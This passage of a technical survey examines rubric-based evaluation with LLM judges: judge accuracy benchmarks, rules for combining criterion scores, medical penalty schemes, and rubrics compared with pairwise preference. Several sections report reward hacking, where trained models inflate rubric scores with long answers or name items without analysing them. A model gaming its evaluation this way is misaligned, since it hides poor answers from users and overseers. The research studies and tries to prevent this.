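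The paper checks the judges' accuracy only by comparing their verdicts with those of another model, GPT-4.1. On HealthBench, the two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more when they judged criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5% for Qwen3-32B). The two smaller judges agreed with it more when they judged criteria together (77.3% against 72.9% for Qwen3-8B, and 72.6% against 70.2% for Llama). After SARA training, Qwen3-8B's joint agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1%, so the training made this judge more consistent by moving it towards its separate verdicts, which were apparently worse. Llama's joint agreement rose to 75.5%.

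### How accurate single-criterion verdicts are

Human labels give a better test. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduce RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 yes/no judgments on the work of AI agents. About two thirds concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern coding agents' full records of messages, tool calls and results, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% (kappa 0.81). The team then settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The team had already removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, so the benchmark's criteria are cleaner than those in everyday use.

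Because the coding agents met 83% of their criteria, Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge recognises and the share of unmet ones. A judge that always says yes scores 50%, as does guessing. These are some of the results, in per cent, for separate calls to models available in spring 2026:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
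|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges were about as accurate as the annotators, even though the final labels came from the annotators' own verdicts, which favours the annotators. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5.4 led on coding records but scored only 86.4% on criteria about reasoning in research reports, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on criteria about how coding agents planned their work and 72.1% on criteria about how they used their tools.

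Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. In partial satisfaction, the judge accepts incomplete evidence. For example, one criterion required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and the role of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B marked it as met because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In requirement expansion, the judge adds a requirement that is not in the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct description of a filter for copied code because the answer did not call the filter a necessary safeguard.

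A judge can also replace the criterion with a more familiar rule. When one criterion required a coding agent to write to the user in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

The same model can be strict on one task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, and more lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. The errors of the three leading judges overlapped by 16% on reports and 21% on coding records, which is low but still more than chance would produce. If two judges each erred independently on 8% of items, both would be wrong on about 4% of the items that either got wrong.

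Changing the instructions can shift this balance, but the right change depends on the judge. On a fifth of the coding items, telling the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps only where the judge is usually right. If a single call is right with probability $p$, a majority of $k$ calls (for odd $k$) is right with probability

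$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Taking the majority vote of three calls raises the probability of a correct verdict from 0.8 to about 0.90, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.22. On coding records, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 4.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine, because it was wrong more often than right on a fifth of the criteria, and extra votes made those errors more likely.

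### Whether separate verdicts are more accurate

Peng and colleagues also put several criteria into one call, using the same fifth of the benchmark. On coding records, the loss was large. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with separate calls for five of the six judges:

| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
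|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 | −9.5 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 | +6.6 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 | −15.4 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 | −21.7 |

The individual figures are imprecise because this subset has only about 170 coding items, few of which are unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's gain with three criteria is probably noise. The overall direction is still clear. A likely reason is that the evidence for each criterion is scattered through a long record, so the judge has to search it for several things at once.

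On research reports, the changes were much smaller, ranging from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The pattern was even weaker for shorter outputs. In the test that measured costs, Rao and Callison-Burch found a significant difference in accuracy between the two modes in only four of 27 combinations of judge and dataset, and each mode was more accurate in two of those four.

Results on *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ordinary instruction-following, appear to favour separate calls more strongly. The benchmark contains 3,486 single-criterion judgments on real model answers, with criteria that people wrote or checked. When the judges explained their reasoning first, GPT-4.1 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with joint ones, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 77.4% and 69.9%. Both judges also did better when they gave reasons before their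 verdicts, with both kinds of call.

However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favours separate calls. Four models, including GPT-4.1, first judged each whole checklist in one call, and the team discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. If they now agreed on a criterion, their shared verdict became its label, and it went into the easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' arguments and gave their own verdicts. The team put the criteria on which these two agreed in the hard set and dropped the rest.

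At least one of the four models therefore got each benchmark item wrong in a joint call, and every easy label is a verdict that GPT-4.1 gave in a separate call. GPT-4.1's score of 95.7% on the easy set with separate calls thus mostly measures how often it agrees with its own earlier verdicts. On the hard set, where other models decided the labels, separate calls scored 4 points higher than joint calls for GPT-4.1 and 5 points higher for Qwen2.5-32B. Two people checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85% of them.

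The same selection affects the ranking of judges. On the hard set, o3 scored 84.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, GPT-4.1 63.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 55.7%. But o3 helped set the labels, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the four models whose disagreements defined the set. The comparison between types of criteria is probably more reliable. Four judges all had trouble checking whether an answer kept to an assigned persona, where the standard is vague. When checking whether items appeared in the required order, GPT-OSS-120B was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-4o 61.3%.

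## Combining criterion verdicts into one judgment

Accurate verdicts on single criteria aren't enough to decide which answer is better. In the pasta example, each answer met three of the four criteria, so the winner depends on the rule for combining the verdicts. Some rules let a strength on one criterion make up for a failure on another, and others don't. The weights on the criteria can come from the rubric's author, the judge or human ratings.

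### Weighted sums

Most rubrics add up the verdicts. If $v_i$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria met, and both pasta answers score 0.75. If naming the right cause has a weight of 3 and the other criteria have a weight of 1 each, A scores 5/6, or 0.83, and B scores 3/6, or 0.50. If the length limit has the weight of 3 instead, the two scores swap.

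The same formula works with partial credit. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) counts a met criterion as 1, a partly met one as 0.5, an omission as 0 and an error as −0.5. One answer met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 2.5 out of 7, or 35.71 out of 100.

Counting yes/no verdicts produces many ties, because $n$ equally weighted criteria allow only $n+1$ different totals. Adding up the judge's confidence that each criterion is met gives finer scores, but *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that equal weights then no longer give criteria equal influence. Suppose that on a clear criterion the judge's average confidence is 0.95 for answers that meet it and 0.05 for answers that don't, and that on a vague criterion the averages are 0.6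 and 0.4. Meeting the clear criterion then raises the total, on average, 4.5 times as much as meeting the vague one.

Correcting this imbalance can make the ranking worse. With Mistral-7B as judge, Fan and colleagues measured how often the scores ranked a whole group of answers correctly, with answers that truly met more criteria scoring higher. Graded scores were correct for 75.3% of groups and yes/no scores for 31.4%, since a tie between unequal answers counted as a failure. Rescaling the graded scores to give every criterion the same influence lowered their success rate to 70.3%, partly because it magnified the noise in criteria the judge was unsure about. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers worked better.

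A developer can also leave the weighing to the judge, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation. The judge reads the whole rubric, with a label for each criterion's importance, and returns a single score. The developer doesn't have to tune numerical weights, but the weighing is hidden, as it is in single-preference judging. Judges may also weigh criteria differently from people, as they did with the human rubrics in RubricBench.

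### Points and penalties in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each one and gave every criterion between −10 and +10 points. Negative points apply when an answer does something undesirable. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which follows the official protocol, the score for a conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the highest possible positive total:

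$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The benchmark score is the average over conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment with clotting factor, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four criteria:

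- Tells the user to call for emergency help within the first two sentences (+10).
- Fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
- Mentions giving fluids (+7).
- Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose (+8).

The answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't say to call for help, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise each negative answer score to zero, whereas the official protocol limits only the final average. If a model scores −0.12 on one conversation and 0.60 on another, its average is 0.24 under the official rule and 0.30 under theirs.

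Other rubrics treat penalties differently. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark on clinical evidence, also sets a floor of zero for each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives credit for every penalty an answer avoids, and divides by the total of all points regardless of sign. The table applies the three rules to possible answers to the haemophilia question:

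| Answer | Points | HealthBench, one conversation | Floor at zero | Credit for avoided penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful advice | −10 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Fluids only | −3 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fluids and a dose, no call for help | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Immediate call for help, no treatment | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

With a floor on scores, the two worst answers tie. Giving credit for avoided penalties never changes the order of answers to the same prompt. If $P$ is the total of the positive points and $N$ the total of the penalties, a score of $s$ becomes $(Ps+N)/(P+N)$, which always rises with $s$. The credit can still change the ranking of models over a whole benchmark, because $P$ and $N$ differ between prompts.

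The size of a penalty reflects a judgment about how bad the fault is. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, an answer earns 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, while it loses 1 for failing a formatting criterion. These weights are meant to keep a well-formatted but dangerous answer from scoring well. Badly chosen penalties can cancel out real differences in quality, as happened with some legal rubrics.

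Adding up points also favours long answers, because extra material can meet more criteria. HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, therefore introduced an adjustment for length. For an answer of $\ell$ characters, the adjusted score is

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies this to HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, with $c = 7.84 \times 10^{-5}$. After the adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B scored 25.3 out of 100 with answers averaging about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2 with answers averaging about 1,700. These figures imply that KMed-31B would have led by about 42 to 39 without the adjustment, so the choice of $c$ determined which model ranked higher.

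### Criteria that overlap

The haemophilia rubric counts the call for help twice. An answer that puts it first gains 10 points and avoids a 10-point penalty. Adding that one sentence to the start of the answer above would raise its score from −0.12 to 0.68, a change of 20 points out of 25. The physicians may have intended this, because the two criteria together separate an early call (+10) from a late one (0) and from none (−10). But someone who compares the 10 points for the call with the 8 for the dose will underestimate how much the call affects the score.

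Overlap can also be accidental. Suppose we add a fifth criterion to the pasta checklist, "mentions that air pressure falls with altitude". Answer A meets it and B doesn't, so A now wins four to three instead of tying. The new criterion adds almost nothing to "names lower air pressure as the cause", so the cause now counts twice even though every weight is still 1.

RRD tries to prevent this by giving correlated criteria lower weights, which improved accuracy on JudgeBench. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested the same weighting with the criteria and verdicts held fixed and found no consistent improvement. Correlation is also an imperfect sign of overlap. Good answers are often both accurate and clear, so a rule based on correlation would lower the weights of accuracy and clarity even though they are different qualities.

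Criteria can also depend on one another without measuring the same thing. For example, an answer might earn points for stating the correct dose of a drug that it should not have recommended. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a plain sum does not account for these dependencies. Its method builds a graph of the dependencies in each rubric and adjusts the criterion scores before combining them.

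### Must-pass criteria

In a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting enough minor criteria. A must-pass rule prevents this by multiplying the verdicts instead of adding them:

$$S = \prod_i v_i$$

Under an all-or-nothing rule, failing one criterion makes the score 0. In PhysicianBench, a medical benchmark described in *InclusionMed* (2026), a model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint. This rule is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge is right on 95% of verdicts and its errors are independent, a flawless answer will fail a rubric of ten must-pass criteria 40% of the time. If the ten criteria were weighted equally instead, the same errors would lower the answer's score by only 5 points out of 100 on average.

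A compromise is to sort the criteria into groups, require every criterion in a group to hold, and add up the groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes this for rubrics that serve as a reward in training. Let $q_i$ be 1 if an answer satisfies criterion $i$ or avoids the fault it describes, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of group $k$. The score is then

$$S = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

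The method, ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, which is a fault that cancels the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

To see what raises the score under each rule, the team edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the average change. Paraphrasing alone changed all three scores by about 1 point.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in must-pass groups | ProRubric |
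|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important advice and still score higher by mentioning one more item. Grouping removed the reward for mentioning items, but only the full method clearly penalized the needless test.

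Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of criterion verdicts raised its score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

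With ProRubric, the two scores were 35.0 and 36.8, better than with the weighted sum but still well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. Two alternatives to must-pass rules also helped. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them recovered a third of the loss, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. All these scores came from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not from clinicians.

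### Weights learned from human ratings

A developer can estimate the weights from people's overall ratings instead of choosing them. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) did this for conversations between users and an assistant that answers questions about Microsoft's cloud service. Raters scored each conversation, usually from 1 to 4, on the user's overall satisfaction and on eight qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the presence of citations.

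The method has three steps:

1. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each of the nine questions in a separate call, and the system records the probability of every possible answer.
2. A small neural network turns these probabilities into a short list of numbers, $z$.
3. The network predicts how a particular rater $a$ would score overall satisfaction.

The last step uses weights $V$ that all raters share and a correction $V^a$ for each rater:

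$$\hat{p}_a(y) = \text{softmax}\big((V + V^a)\,z\big)_y, \qquad \hat{y}_a = \sum_{y=1}^{4} y\,\hat{p}_a(y)$$

The softmax function turns the network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and $\hat{y}_a$ is the average score weighted by those probabilities. The corrections account for differences in what raters value and how generously they score.

The team trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations by 24 raters, then tested it on 223 real ones. The error is the root mean squared difference from the rater's score:

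| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Error | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| The judge's overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The judge's overall score, adjusted to each rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| The same network with the rater's own criterion scores | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The judge's overall score was less accurate than giving every conversation the same score, and adjusting it to each rater helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from the eight extra questions. The correlation fell to 0.20 without the corrections for individual raters, and to 0.08 without the question about whether citations were present. Leaving out the question on redundancy made no significant difference.

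The error and the correlation are hard to reconcile. On the simulated conversations, Hashemi and colleagues report that the predictions explain about three quarters of the variance in the ratings, but a correlation of 0.40 can explain at most 16%. Both can be right only if the two calculations grouped the data differently, for example if the correlation was an average within raters. The judge is also an old model, and the test covers a single topic. Still, the last row of the table shows that accurate criterion scores would have helped more than any change to the network.

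### When the rubric doesn't determine a winner

One rule, Pareto dominance, needs no weights. Under this rule, answer A beats answer B if A is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Any set of positive weights would then also favour A. But when each answer is better on some criterion, as in the pasta example, the rule gives no winner.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show that such conflicts can leave the winner open even when every criterion verdict is certain. A user asks how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while answer B gives one short recommendation. The last two columns show two possible sets of weights:

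| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under weighting 1, and B wins by the same margin under weighting 2. Both weightings are consistent with the rubric, so the rubric alone doesn't determine whether A or B wins.

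The general test is that a winner is supported only if every permitted weighting picks it. Let $x_i$ be +1 if A is better on criterion $i$, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal, and let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of permitted weightings, each adding up to 1. A is the supported winner if

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_i w_i x_i > 0$$

and B is if the maximum of the same sum is below 0. Otherwise the rubric leaves the pair undecided. If any positive weights are allowed, only Pareto dominance passes the test.

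Narrower limits on the weights settle more pairs. Suppose there are four criteria, each with a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, and A is better on three of them. Even if the criterion that favours B has the maximum weight, A wins by 0.60 to 0.40. If safety is the one criterion that favours B and the limits instead allow it a weight of up to 0.55, B could win by 0.55 to 0.45, so the pair stays undecided.

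### Whether judges notice that a pair is undecided

To test this, Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as addition or comparing two numbers. A program checked every answer on five yes/no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs, each answer was better than the other on at least one criterion.

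In the main experiment, the judges saw only the exact result on each criterion, not the answers themselves. Their instructions were to apply the Pareto rule, declare conflicts undecided, and use no weights, priorities or majority votes. Six open models that did not use step-by-step reasoning handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but they named an unsupported winner in 9% (Mistral Small) to 81% (GLM-4-9B) of the conflicts.

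When the team swapped the order of the two answers, 577 of these choices stayed with the same answer, and many others changed. All 577 were for the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instruction had banned this majority rule.

Reasoning almost eliminated these mistakes. Three open models with reasoning switched on judged every possible combination of five results and broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 verdicts on conflicts.

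But better reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. GPT-6.1 Sol read the actual text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. Under the explicit Pareto rule, it named no winner in any of the 400 cases. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 cases, nearly always doing so when one answer was ahead by four criteria to one, and rarely when each was better on one. In 119 of the 176, or 29.8% of all 400, it didn't state the premise that its choice depended on, such as a priority for one criterion.

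The 29.8% measures missing disclosure rather than disobedience, since these instructions didn't forbid picking a winner. They also made explanations optional, and 52 of the 119 outputs contained none. A prompt that asked for the deciding premise might lower the figure considerably.

### Disagreement that the rule can't remove

A verdict that follows correctly from the criterion scores can still differ from the human verdict it should match. Pan and colleagues measured this without a language model. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people rate each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then pick an overall winner.

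When applied to each rater's own criterion scores, the Pareto rule disagreed with that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. Disagreement rose to 28.8% when the rule used the average scores of the other three raters instead. The scores of a single other rater did about as badly in a separate comparison, so averaging was not the cause.

The rule was the same each time, so the difference comes from whose scores it used. The 0.6% may be so low partly because of a halo effect in the raters' own scores. Even so, a judge whose criterion scores match an average rater's may often pick a different winner than a particular user would.

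HUMAINE, a dataset of human comparisons of chatbots, shows what happens when a developer adds trade-offs to decide more pairs. People compared two models on task performance, communication, interaction and trust and safety, and picked an overall winner. The table covers 30,425 comparisons. The last two columns show how often a rule's winner was the opposite of the person's choice, leaving out cases where the person called a tie:

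| Rule | Pairs decided | Disagreement, all decided pairs | Disagreement, pairs the row above left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | 78.0% | 0.9% | – |
| Each weight between 0.20 and 0.40 | 80.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Equal weights | 87.8% | 1.9% | 13.1% |

Limiting the weights increased the share of pairs decided by 2.5 percentage points, but on these extra pairs the rule disagreed with people more than four times as often as Pareto dominance did. Equal weights decided many more pairs, with an even higher risk of disagreement. The overall disagreement rate of 1.9% is low because most of the pairs are easy, so it understates the risk on the harder ones.

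Basing the weights on people's own choices doesn't remove the risk either. On MultiPref, the team estimated each rater's permitted weights from up to four of their earlier choices on conflicting pairs. This settled 110 more comparisons, but the result contradicted the rater in 15.1% of those where the rater had picked a winner.

### Declaring the trade-off when a winner is necessary

An "undecided" verdict is unacceptable for many purposes. A developer who must ship one of two models has to choose, and a leaderboard that often gives no verdict is of little use.

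Pan and colleagues accept this and propose that the developer declare the extra premise, such as equal weights or a priority for safety, and record which verdicts depend on it. A program can then calculate the winner from the criterion verdicts, so the judge no longer has to weigh the criteria. The developer should also check the added verdicts separately against human choices, because their error rate can be high even when the overall rate is low.

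For the campus question, one could declare that a user who asks for directions wants one clear recommendation, so the last two criteria count more. Someone who disagrees can then challenge that premise. Equal weights would not favor either answer, since both would score 0.50.

The test covers only weighted sums, which can't express a rule that no amount of good advice makes up for a missing call for emergency help. A rubric with such a requirement needs a separate must-pass check before any weighing.

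## Criteria against direct preference on the same outputs

If a rubric's criteria, verdicts and weights are all sound, it should rank answers at least as well as a direct choice between them. Few studies have checked this with the same judges and the same outputs. In the most detailed one, practising lawyers ranked legal work much better by direct choice than with a rubric. But experiments show that language-model judges are easier to mislead when they choose directly.

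### The case for comparing

An early argument for comparison came from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they assign a value to one alone. Researchers in educational assessment, including Alastair Pollitt in 2012, applied this idea to essays and other complex work, for which rubric-based marks can be unreliable. Markers only choose the better of two pieces, and a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry turns many of these choices into a ranking.

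One advantage is that a marker's strictness cancels out. Suppose that marker $r$ would give essay $i$ the score

$$x_{ri} = q_i + b_r + e_{ri}$$

where $q_i$ is the essay's quality, $b_r$ is how lenient the marker is and $e_{ri}$ is random error. The difference between the marker's scores for two essays is then

$$x_{ri} - x_{rj} = (q_i - q_j) + (e_{ri} - e_{rj})$$

which no longer contains $b_r$. A strict marker and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still agree on which essay is better.

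Another argument for direct preference is that experienced readers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that are hard to list in advance. A rubric directs attention to the qualities its author thought of, so a judge using it may miss others.

### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. The tasks include analysing a court order and redrafting an indemnification clause. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. The rubrics award points for content, structure and style, and deduct them for faults such as invented facts.

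A fair comparison needs a standard of quality that doesn't come from either method. Defining quality by people's preferences would favor preference judging, and defining it by rubrics would favor rubric judging. The team therefore built differences in quality into the outputs by prompting Claude Opus 4.6 to write each one at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level. The prompt applied that level to six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The team deliberately kept the differences subtle. In a check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs.

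The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or picked the better output in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

| Measure | Preferences | Rubric scores |
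|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate (how often the higher level came out ahead) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time for one score or one choice | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in win rates runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in how strictly the lawyers scored can't explain it either, because each lawyer who used a rubric scored all three levels of a task.

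The advantage of preferences was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, whose win rates were 55.7% with preferences and 50.6% with rubrics. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about qualities that only experienced readers recognise, because these lawyers should have gained the most from choosing freely.

### How a modest win rate becomes a large correlation

The gap looks moderate in win rates but very large in rank correlations because the win rate is based on one lawyer's judgment at a time, while the correlation is based on the ranking for a task after the team pooled all the lawyers' judgments.

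Thirty tasks with three pairs of levels each make 90 comparisons, so each comparison has about 17 preferences. If 17 independent votes are each right with probability 0.669, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with 64% if each vote is right with probability 0.542. Majority voting is only an illustration here; the team fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences and averaged the rubric scores.

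The correlation then stretches the gap further. Let $p_1$ be the share of tasks in which the pooled judgments put good above intermediate, $p_2$ the share with excellent above good, and $p_3$ the share with excellent above intermediate. With three levels and no ties, the mean Spearman correlation works out to

$$\bar\rho = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2} + p_3 - 1$$

If all three shares are 93%, the correlation is 0.86, and if all three are 64%, it is 0.28. The actual shares were:

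| Pair of levels | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |

The preferences come close to the illustration, while the rubric scores fall below it and are statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. This is probably because pooling removes only independent errors. If a task's rubric rewards the wrong things, every lawyer who uses it makes the same mistake, and adding lawyers won't correct the ranking. The win rates are the better guide for a developer who plans to ask one judge once.

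### Length and the intended order

Model judges also had higher win rates with preferences in all eight cases that the team tested. These are five of them, in per cent:

| Judge | Preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9 | 42.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0 | 46.5 |

However, the model judges' high win rates are weak evidence of good judgment, because the outputs intended to be better were almost always longer. The typical excellent output was twice as long as the intermediate one. A judge that always picked the longer output would have had a win rate of 99.3%.

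To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent output in each pair stayed the same, but Claude had rewritten the other to be the longer of the two. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The team splits the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a remainder $Q$. If being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, then

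$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

so $L$ is 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ is 7.0. About 66% of the advantage above chance is therefore associated with length, although the confidence interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%. Some of that may be legitimate, since a longer legal analysis can cover more exceptions and risks. The rewriting may also have changed the outputs in other ways.

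With length balanced, the same estimates give preferences a win rate of 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the lawyers didn't score the rewritten outputs with the rubrics, so it is unknown how much of the gap would remain.

### Why the rubric scores separated the levels so poorly

The two outputs earned the same number of points in about three-quarters of the single-criterion comparisons. When the points differed, the higher-level output was only slightly more likely to score higher. Excellent outputs scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of the single-criterion comparisons and lower in 10.5%.

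Harvey's experts wrote the rubrics before this study, without aiming to measure the six qualities that the prompts varied. The team examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and could still match 67 to one of these qualities, mostly completeness. A criterion that checks whether a memo mentions a filing deadline won't show which of two memos has more careful reasoning about that deadline. Rubrics written for depth and nuance might have done better.

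Deductions caused a separate problem for GPT-5.4. From the intermediate to the excellent level, the average positive points it gave rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but its average deductions grew from 1.9 to 3.0, which more than cancelled the gain. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which it scored excellent above intermediate from 37% to 83%, but hardly changed the lawyers' results. Some of GPT-5.4's deductions may have been correct, since a longer output offers more places to find fault. Telling a model to write excellent work doesn't guarantee fewer errors, so the intended order may sometimes be wrong.

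### How irrelevant features mislead a comparison

In JudgmentBench, a judge that favours long answers looks accurate. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite situation, where an appealing feature is unrelated to quality. They used four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

They first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge favoured. A model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone and even to keep any errors. The judges compared the pair again, or scored each answer again from 1 to 7. The table shows how often the rewritten answer overtook the original winner:

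| Feature added to the losing answer | Pairwise preference | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Elaborate language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were no more resistant on average. These flips are measured against the judge's own earlier verdicts, some of which may have been wrong, rather than against human labels. The judges are also old now.

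In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues wrote prompts with three formatting requirements that a program can check, and created pairs of answers that met all three but differed in style. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict for every pair was a tie. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

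Both formats used the same criterion, so the difference in results comes from seeing the two answers together. When a judge must compare two answers that are equally good on that criterion, style is the only remaining difference. A seven-point scale is also coarse, so it hides small differences in style, but it would hide small differences in quality too.

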